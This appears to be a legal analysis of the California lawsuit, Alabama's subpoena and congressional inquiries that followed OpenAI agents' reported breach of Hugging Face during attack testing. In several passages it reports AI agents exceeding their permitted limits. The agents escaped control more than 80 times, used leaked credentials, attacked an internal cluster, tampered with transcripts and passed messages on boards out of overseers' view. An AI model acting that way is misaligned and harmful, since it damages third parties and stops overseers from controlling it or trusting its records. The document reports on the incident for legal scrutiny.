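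Civil claims avoid much of the difficulty, particularly in California. Since January 2026, a company that developed or used an AI system can't defend a civil case there by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The state still has to prove the rest of its case, including that OpenAI's own conduct caused the harm. Bonta made a similar point at the press conference announcing the suit, saying, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

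### How California came to sue

Bonta had more history with OpenAI than any of the fifteen signatories. In 2025 OpenAI effectively needed his office's approval to restructure as a more conventional company. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) announced concessions after an 18-month investigation, including a promise that "safety will be prioritized". The result was an agreement that California can enforce, and Iowa has no equivalent. The agreement was binding and required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico.

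Bonta's office opened its investigation of the breach in September, although he said it had been "engaged with this incident since the start". Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* reported that on Thursday, 1 October, he revealed a subpoena seeking details of how secure OpenAI's models were and what risks they posed.

In the complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of every incident. The figure is more than four times the number of cases OpenAI had published by mid-October, though the two counts may define a case differently. This is one side's account, and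 OpenAI may have had legal objections to some requests, but the admission was enough to justify asking for more.

### Bonta's two claims

Bonta sued on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 people or companies that the state may identify later. Because OpenAI is based in California, Bonta avoids the jurisdiction problem that Iowa would have.

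Bonta relies first on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. In *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, Lecher (2026) reports that Bonta says OpenAI "knowingly tested a dangerous product" without proper oversight and misled the public about it. The deception claim rests largely on OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and sandboxes. Bonta also says OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If OpenAI had published those policies, this could become his best evidence of deception, because it is much easier to prove that a company broke a written rule than a general promise of care.

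The word "unlawful" lets California base a claim on a violation of almost any other law. The complaint's caption, however, cites neither a computer-crime statute nor SB 53, the state's AI safety law. Both omissions are understandable, since the breach fell far short of SB 53's billion-dollar threshold for a catastrophe and Bonta would face the same intent problem in any computer-crime claim.

His other claim is public nuisance, an old doctrine that covers unreasonable interference with rights the public shares, such as health and safety, when it affects a considerable number of people. It doesn't require a sale or a misled customer. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann,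 2026) reports that Bonta fears for power grids, hospitals and banks.

The nuisance claim depends heavily on the risk of future harm, because the attack on Hugging Face is over and the agents didn't shut down a power grid. The 80 incidents suggest a continuing danger, but OpenAI can cite its new safeguards as evidence that little is left for a court to stop. California's courts have been receptive to ambitious nuisance cases, and in 2017 an appeals court held former lead-paint makers responsible for helping to clean up old houses. The claim may be riskier in other states. Oklahoma's attorney general signed the August letter, but the state's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to apply public nuisance to opioid marketing.

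Much of Bonta's factual case matches what OpenAI has admitted, but one passage could mislead. He writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face "informed" it of the attack. OpenAI says it found the agents through its internal alert of 19 July and then told Hugging Face. The delay supports Bonta's case under either account.

### Remedies, OpenAI's response and where the case stands

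California wants an injunction, abatement (an order to remove the nuisance) and civil penalties, which punish the company and go to the government. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he objects to. Barmann reports a request for "monetary damages", which would compensate victims for their losses, but the caption doesn't list them.

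OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He cited the company's technical and independent reports and its stronger safeguards, and promised to keep working "constructively" with Bonta's office. His point about other labs is a fair complaint about whom California chose to sue, but a weak legal defence. It could even help Bonta, because a well-known risk is foreseeable. According to Mills, OpenAI also announced on the day of the suit that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing.

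The nonprofits had sued under the same Unfair Competition Law a few days earlier, also in San Francisco. Since 2004, private plaintiffs using that law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. Bonta doesn't have to show this, so his suit is more likely to reach the question of whether OpenAI's testing was unfair.

The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that on 22 November Bonta again accused OpenAI, in his weekly newsletter, of putting "growth and speed ahead of safety". Defendants in California normally have 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so OpenAI's deadline was no earlier than 16 December. OpenAI can answer the allegations or first ask the judge to dismiss one or both claims, and the nuisance claim is the more obvious target for dismissal.

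## Alabama's subpoena and the other inquiries

Alabama, one of the fifteen signatories, took formal legal action in August, before California sued in November. Katherine Robertson, chief counsel to Attorney General Steve Marshall, signed a subpoena to OpenAI on 20 August, seventeen days after the letter. Marshall's office sent it by certified mail to Che Chang, OpenAI's general counsel, and announced it on 24 August. OpenAI had until 10:00 on Monday 14 September to deliver written answers and documents.

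The Alabama Attorney General's subpoena, titled *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation*, contains sixteen requests, all concerning evidence. Marshall had signed a letter asking OpenAI to stop its attack tests and leave its internal critics alone, but the subpoena does not order either, and only a court could.

### How the sixteen requests follow the letter

| Category in the letter | Request in the subpoena | Main change |
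|---|---|---|
| 1: the July intrusion | 2 | Adds the testing that led to it |
| 2: OpenAI's discovery of it | 4 | None |
| 3: the research model | 7 | None |
| 4: internal reviews and public statements | None of its own | Request 2 covers them if they relate to the breach |
| 5: exposed credentials | 15, 11 | Request 11 is much broader |
| 6: attack tests, including ExploitGym | 16 | None |
| 7: earlier intrusions | 12 | "Prior" becomes "other" |
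| 8: notes left by agents | 13 | None |
| 9: safety procedures | 14 | Adds concerns about missing procedures |
| 10: concerns and complaints | 8, 9 | OpenAI has to name the people |
| 11: staff involved or with knowledge | 1 | Only those involved in the breach or the testing behind it |
| Not in the letter | 3, 5, 6, 10 | Systems touched, safety measures and damage |

The Next Web counted six requests that repeat the letter almost word for word. Requests 15 and 16 keep the square brackets that the fifteen officials inserted when quoting OpenAI. Request 4 begins "All materials relating in any way to", as the letter's categories do, and has no verb requiring OpenAI to produce them.

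The subpoena repeats at least one of the letter's mistakes. Request 13 still covers notes an agent left "for future versions of itself", which, read narrowly, excludes messages that agents wrote to each other. OpenAI disclosed the message boards two weeks before Robertson signed, so Alabama could have asked for them by name. Requests 2 and 16 should cover most of the messages anyway, because the agents wrote them during the July breach or other ExploitGym runs.

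Robertson's office fixed other problems in the letter. It asked about "other" intrusions instead of "prior" ones, so there is no question of which event they had to precede. It also defined the July intrusion to include any unauthorized access by OpenAI's models that month, so the agents' attack on OpenAI's own research cluster on 19 July clearly counts. Request 11 covers the leaked Hugging Face credentials that agents used in May, which the letter's fifth category did not cover.

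But request 11 also covers any incident in which an agent used "credentials or account information" on a public service, with or without permission. That could include an agent logging in to a customer's shopping account at the customer's request. Alabama presumably didn't want records of such logins, and OpenAI could reasonably leave them out because the request covers only "incidents".

The four new requests are among the most useful. Request 3 requires OpenAI to identify every network, account, credential and device involved in the breach. A full answer would name Organization 1 and the services behind the two read-only accounts, none of which OpenAI has named publicly. Requests 5 and 6, which concern the safety measures around the tests, would produce the records of OpenAI's sandbox tests or reveal that there are few.

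Request 10 covers the damage, harm and loss that anyone suffered. It is less demanding than the others because OpenAI only has to produce enough documents to establish the losses, not every document about them. But OpenAI may not know much about other people's losses, so Hugging Face would be a better source for Hugging Face's losses.

Even without category 4, Alabama's subpoena covers OpenAI's reviews of the breach, because request 2 is for all documents relating to it. A bigger omission is marketing. Alabama is investigating possible deception of consumers but did not request what OpenAI told customers about its testing before July. The state can collect old web pages and advertisements itself, but not drafts or the messages in which staff discussed whether a claim was true. The group of states led by New York may already be getting some of this material through its June subpoena.

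### The instructions that give the subpoena its force

The instructions in Alabama's subpoena forbid OpenAI to destroy or lose anything that may be relevant, and require it to tell the attorney general's office "immediately" if that happens. OpenAI would therefore have to report its own mistakes in preserving evidence, which a state might otherwise discover years later in a lawsuit.

For each relevant document that no longer exists, OpenAI must also give the author, recipient, date, title and contents, and say who was responsible for destroying it and when, how and why it was destroyed. The answers could settle what happened to the machines that OpenAI wiped on 19 and 20 July, since the company would have to say whether anyone had copied them first and, if not, who decided to go ahead. They could also show whether the 5 July copy of the package server's storage still holds the first message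 board.

The instruction is harder to follow for records that software wrote, because nobody can supply a title or recipient for reasoning that was lost when an agent's container reset. Alabama would have to accept a general description of how often this happened and which runs it affected.

OpenAI may withhold privileged material, such as confidential legal advice, but must list each item in a searchable privilege log with its date, author, recipients and subject. The log could be valuable evidence even if Alabama never sees the documents. For instance, if OpenAI withheld a July memo as preparation for litigation, the log entry would help show when OpenAI's duty to preserve evidence began.

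The person who supervised the response must swear an affidavit that the search was "diligent, complete, and comprehensive" and that OpenAI withheld nothing except on grounds of privilege. The affidavit must also list everyone who prepared the response, so Alabama would know whom to question if anything were missing. Lying in a sworn statement can be a crime, so the person signing has a strong reason to check that the response is complete.

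As drafted, OpenAI probably couldn't sign the form honestly. One paragraph states that no documents in the company's possession have been falsified or "by any other means altered". That isn't true of the transcripts that agents tampered with. The form also leaves no room for withholding material because a request is too broad. OpenAI's lawyers would need to add exceptions, and Alabama should welcome them, because a qualified statement that is true is worth more than an unqualified one that isn't. (The form still has "2025" printed on the notary's date line, evidently left over from an earlier case.)

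Robertson's office also tied its definition of the July intrusion to dated versions of two web pages, OpenAI's first post as of 6 August and Hugging Face's technical timeline as of 19 August. This was sensible because OpenAI had already updated its post twice in July. Without the dates, OpenAI could have narrowed the definition by editing its own website, even unintentionally. Alabama needs to have saved copies of both pages for this to work. Request 7 cites the OpenAI post without a date, but there is little doubt about which model it refers to.

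### Whether the recipient holds all the records

The definition of "OpenAI" names six entities, but Robertson addressed the subpoena only to OpenAI OpCo, and the affidavit covers only documents that company possesses or controls. OpenAI could argue that a subsidiary doesn't control the documents of the foundation above it, including those of the foundation board's Safety and Security Committee. The definition doesn't name OpenAI Group PBC, which California later sued, but its general reference to parents and affiliates should include that company. A second subpoena, addressed to the foundation, would be quicker than arguing over who controls its documents.

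The subpoena also uses "agent" in two senses. Requests 1 and 8 require OpenAI to identify every "employee, officer, and agent" of the company who was involved or raised a concern, and there the word has its legal meaning of a person or firm acting on the company's behalf. In requests 11 to 13, it means the software. The definition of "identify" calls for telephone numbers and home or business addresses, so requests 1 and 8 clearly don't cover the roughly 700 AI agents that joined the attack.

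### Producing transcripts, passwords and a model

Much of the subpoena's appendix seems to be written for emails and paper files. It calls for most documents as numbered images of letter-size pages, with no more than 1,000 images in a folder. A transcript of ten million tokens would fill more than 13,000 such pages and would be harder for an investigator to search than the original file. Databases and spreadsheets can stay in their original format, and OpenAI should propose the same for transcripts, server logs and the 20 million entries from the July message board.

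The appendix sensibly asks for a checksum for each file. It also forbids OpenAI to mask any part of a document, although the main instructions allow redactions for privilege. Records of this breach contain other people's passwords and access tokens, some of which may still work. OpenAI should redact those and explain in writing what it removed. Alabama would gain almost nothing from having them, and holding them would make it another target for thieves.

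The research model is the most dangerous item in the subpoena. Request 7 covers "all materials" relating to it, which could include its weights, and the appendix calls for delivery on a disc or an external hard drive. It would be absurd to mail an office in Montgomery a model that helped break into Hugging Face. If Alabama needs to test the model, an expert could do so at OpenAI under supervision.

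### Request 8 and the people who raised concerns

OpenAI must identify every employee, officer or agent who has raised "any concern or complaint" about the safety or security of "any model testing". This demand has no start date and isn't limited to tests involving hacking. Request 9 also requires OpenAI to hand over all documents relating to those people's concerns.

Alabama has good reason to want the names. People who objected to the tests would be the best witnesses to what OpenAI knew, and investigators could speak to them directly instead of relying on the company's summary. If one of them later lost their job, Alabama would already have a record of the complaint and its date. The Next Web suggested reading the request alongside the letter's demand that OpenAI not punish staff who report wrongdoing, and concluded that "the two documents work together".

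They can also work against each other. To answer request 8, OpenAI has to compile a list of its internal critics, which may not have existed before, and managers could learn who is on it. Some critics may have spoken in confidence or used the anonymous reporting channel that California law requires for certain staff, and trying to identify anyone who used the channel would defeat its purpose. Alabama didn't promise in the subpoena to keep the names confidential, and some might appear in public filings if the case went to court. Engineers who know this may be less willing to raise concerns in the future.

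The list would also be much less informative than it sounds. OpenAI employs people to look for problems in its tests, and a literal answer would include nearly all of them, along with anyone who ever complained about a badly configured test server. The few who warned about the package server could be hard to pick out.

Requests 8 and 9 miss some of the most useful complaints. Request 9 covers only people whom OpenAI names in response to request 8, so it leaves out anonymous warnings. It also leaves out warnings from outside researchers, which the letter's tenth category included. Request 14 partly makes up for this because it covers concerns about missing safety procedures no matter who raised them.

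The request is more likely to expose employees than protect them unless Alabama narrows it. The state could limit it to the ExploitGym runs and the package server from April to July 2026. OpenAI's outside lawyers could compile the list without showing it to managers, replace the names with codes, and give the attorney general's office the key to the codes under a confidentiality agreement. They should tell the employees first, and should not identify anyone who reported anonymously unless that person volunteers.

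### Grounds for objecting, and what happens if OpenAI refuses

OpenAI could object to much more than request 8. Requests 11 and 12 also lack time limits, as The Next Web pointed out, and request 16 covers every attack test the company has ever run. None of the sixteen requests mentions Alabama's consumers or anything OpenAI did in the state. Even the request about harm covers losses to "any person", wherever they live.

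These objections would probably narrow the subpoena rather than defeat it. Under a test that the US Supreme Court set for federal agencies in 1950, and that many state courts have followed, an investigator's demand must have a lawful purpose, seek reasonably relevant information and be precise enough to follow. The investigator doesn't have to prove a violation first, and can say that the purpose is to find out whether Alabamians were harmed. But OpenAI could fairly ask what catch-all requests about every test have to do with a sale to someone in Alabama. That is harder to answer because the subpoena includes no request about marketing.

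A more technical objection, that the subpoena asks for more than the law allows, has some force. The subpoena relies on section 8-19-9 of the Alabama Code. As reproduced in Justia's *2023 Code of Alabama* (2023), the section lets the attorney general summon people to produce "relevant papers, documents, and physical evidence" and put them under oath. It doesn't mention written answers, yet requests 1, 3, 5 and 8 require OpenAI to write lists and explanations. Winning this point might not help the company much, because Alabama could put an OpenAI employee under oath and ask the same questions.

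Alabama can't fine OpenAI for ignoring the subpoena, but under the same section the attorney general may ask a court to order compliance if a recipient fails to obey "without lawful excuse". A judge would then consider OpenAI's objections and could narrow the requests. OpenAI would risk contempt of court only if it disobeyed the resulting order. Because the company is in San Francisco, it could also dispute an Alabama court's power over it before the court considered the merits.

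The section doesn't set out a way for OpenAI to challenge the subpoena first. Under Alabama's telemarketing law, by contrast, a recipient can petition a court to change or cancel a subpoena within ten days or before its due date, whichever is longer, according to LegalFix's *Section 8-19A-16* (2019). Without such a procedure, OpenAI's practical choice is to send written objections, hand over what it doesn't dispute and negotiate about the rest. It might still find a judge willing to hear a challenge. Kelley Drye's *Alaska Can Ask Ya (For Documents)* reports that a car dealership in Alaska refused a consumer-protection subpoena about hidden fees and petitioned a court to quash it.

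### What OpenAI had provided by the deadline

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, nineteen days before the deadline. The report answers parts of several requests but doesn't replace the underlying records, and nobody has sworn that it is complete.

Two days after the deadline, Robertson told CBS News that Alabama had "been in contact with OpenAI, certainly hadn't received everything that we sought" (Knowles 2026, *Katherine Robertson*). In the interview, she neither accused OpenAI of refusing to comply nor threatened to go to court. Her words suggest that OpenAI had provided something, but she didn't say what. Companies often answer a broad subpoena in stages, so an incomplete response on 16 September could mean that the two sides had agreed on more time or that OpenAI was stalling.

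Robertson said the state wanted OpenAI to admit "here's what we did wrong" and explain how it would fix the problem. She said she would decide on further legal action after that. OpenAI's August report had partly done both, which may have reduced the urgency. Alabama isn't publicly known to have asked a court to enforce the subpoena since, and neither side has announced that OpenAI finished responding. California's attorney general has complained that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages, so Alabama has reason to check what it received against each of the sixteen requests.

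### The other signatories after the 2026 elections

Alabama appears to be the only signatory that has publicly issued a subpoena over the breach. Florida's lawsuit is older and concerns ChatGPT. Marshall announced Alabama's investigation in a press release, but attorneys general often investigate in private, so the other states' silence is only weak evidence that they have done nothing. Alaska, which didn't sign the letter, has a law that forbids its attorney general from publicly naming the target of a consumer-protection investigation, according to Kelley Drye.

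At least four of the fifteen offices will change hands in January. Blevins (2026) reported in *Robertson's AG win gives both sides of the Iron Bowl something* that Robertson won Alabama's election with 54.9% of the vote and will succeed Marshall. She was running for the office when she signed the subpoena, so publicity about a rogue AI may have helped her campaign. OpenAI can't expect the change of attorney general to end the Alabama investigation, because Robertson has been leading it.

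The letter's main author is leaving. Brenna Bird conceded to a Democrat, Nate Willems, with less than two percentage points between them, according to 1430 KASI's *Republican Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird concedes race to Democrat Nate Willems* (2026). Democrats also won the offices in Texas and Kansas. Rosenzweig-Ziff (2026), in *Democratic wins in state AG races give Trump a new headache*, reported what the three winners plan to do:

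| State | Incoming attorney general | Relevant plans |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa | Nate Willems | Revive the consumer-protection division |
| Texas | Nathan Johnson | Focus on antitrust and consumer protection, rebuild the staff and review Ken Paxton's initiatives |
| Kansas | Chris Mann | Make the office nonpartisan and review the previous attorney general's lawsuits |

None of these plans mentions OpenAI. NPR's *New wave of Democratic attorneys general may reshape the justice system* (2026) notes that attorneys general have wide discretion to drop what their predecessors started. A letter is easy to drop because there is no case to close. But two of the three want to do more consumer-protection work, and a Democrat has already sued OpenAI in California over the breach. Johnson would first have to replace the many lawyers who left under Paxton, which makes a large new investigation in Texas less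 likely in early 2027.

OpenAI shouldn't relax its legal hold because of the elections. The fifteen officials wrote "in our capacities as" attorneys general, so the request belongs to their offices, and any successors can rely on it.

### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

The questions that Casar and 28 other House Democrats sent in their letter of 10 August were in some ways better than those in Alabama's subpoena. They asked for the exact task prompt and scoring incentives that OpenAI had given the agents. They also asked how many times in the past year an internal model or agent had acted outside its permitted limits, and how many of those cases OpenAI had disclosed. They wanted to know whether OpenAI had reported the software flaws its models found to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and whether the monitoring systems Reuters mentioned had been disconnected.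 Finally, they asked what OpenAI still didn't know, which a request for documents could not establish.

OpenAI replied to Casar's group on 31 August, a week after the deadline, and the members could do little except complain that the reply was incomplete. Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* reports that members of a Senate homeland security subcommittee have also written to Altman asking for answers. Such letters are more effective when a committee is prepared to follow them with a subpoena. Casar's group couldn't count on that because Democrats were in the minority in the House.

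That is about to change because the November elections flipped control of Congress, according to O'Brien (2026), in *Democrats swipe 5 attorney general posts. What's next?* From January, Democrats will choose the chairs of House committees, who can usually issue subpoenas or call a vote on them. Casar's group had already asked for hearings and a full investigation. A House committee could more easily demand records about OpenAI's testing in general, because it would only need to show a link to possible legislation or oversight, not a connection to a particular state or consumer. It couldn't win penalties or refunds, which would still require a lawsuit.

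The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, is also reportedly looking into the breach. The commission usually keeps its investigations confidential, so the report says little about how far any inquiry has gone. It can issue a civil investigative demand, its equivalent of a subpoena, for written answers as well as documents. The recipient can petition the commission to limit or cancel the demand, and if the recipient still refuses to comply, the commission has to go to federal court. A federal demand would avoid two of the arguments OpenAI could have with Alabama, over written answers and over the reach of one state's authority. OpenAI would gain little from treating the two investigations differently, since it would be hard to explain giving a record to one and withholding it from the other.

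### The dispute over federal limits on state AI laws

The states' role also depends on a dispute, older than the breach, over whether they may regulate AI. In May 2025 the House passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision in July by 99 votes to 1, after attorneys general from both parties had objected. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a single national policy. Supporters of a single policy argue that companies can't follow fifty sets of rules. Opponents reply that Congress hasn't passed comprehensive rules, so blocking the states would leave no one regulating AI.

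Alabama's investigation is fairly safe from this for now. The state legislature enacted the provision behind the subpoena in 1981, as Justia's *2006 Alabama Code* (2006) shows, and it is a general law that covers used cars as well as chatbots. An executive order can't repeal it. Congress could override general laws like this where they affect AI, but proposals to limit state AI laws have often made exceptions for ordinary consumer protection.

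If Alabama won and asked a judge to decide how OpenAI must isolate or monitor its models, OpenAI could argue that the state was in effect regulating AI development. A narrower order requiring OpenAI to tell customers the truth about its testing would be much easier to defend. The letter's request for a halt is closer to the broader order, and it came from fifteen Republicans whose party's president wants fewer state rules on AI.

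Marshall seemed aware of the tension when he said in his office's announcement that states had to protect their consumers while striking "the appropriate balance to foster innovation". Robertson told CBS that attorneys general have tools "a lot more agile" than anything Congress does, and dismissed technology executives' calls for regulation as "CYA", slang for covering oneself against blame. She said companies that ask for rules probably want a competitive advantage or have lost control of their AI.

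Robertson is right about how quickly states can act. Alabama issued its subpoena within a month of OpenAI's first announcement, without waiting for a new law. Speed helps less in deciding how a company should contain a dangerous model. That takes technical staff, which few states have, and the standard should be the same in every state. A federal law could set that standard and still let attorneys general investigate companies that mislead people about meeting it.
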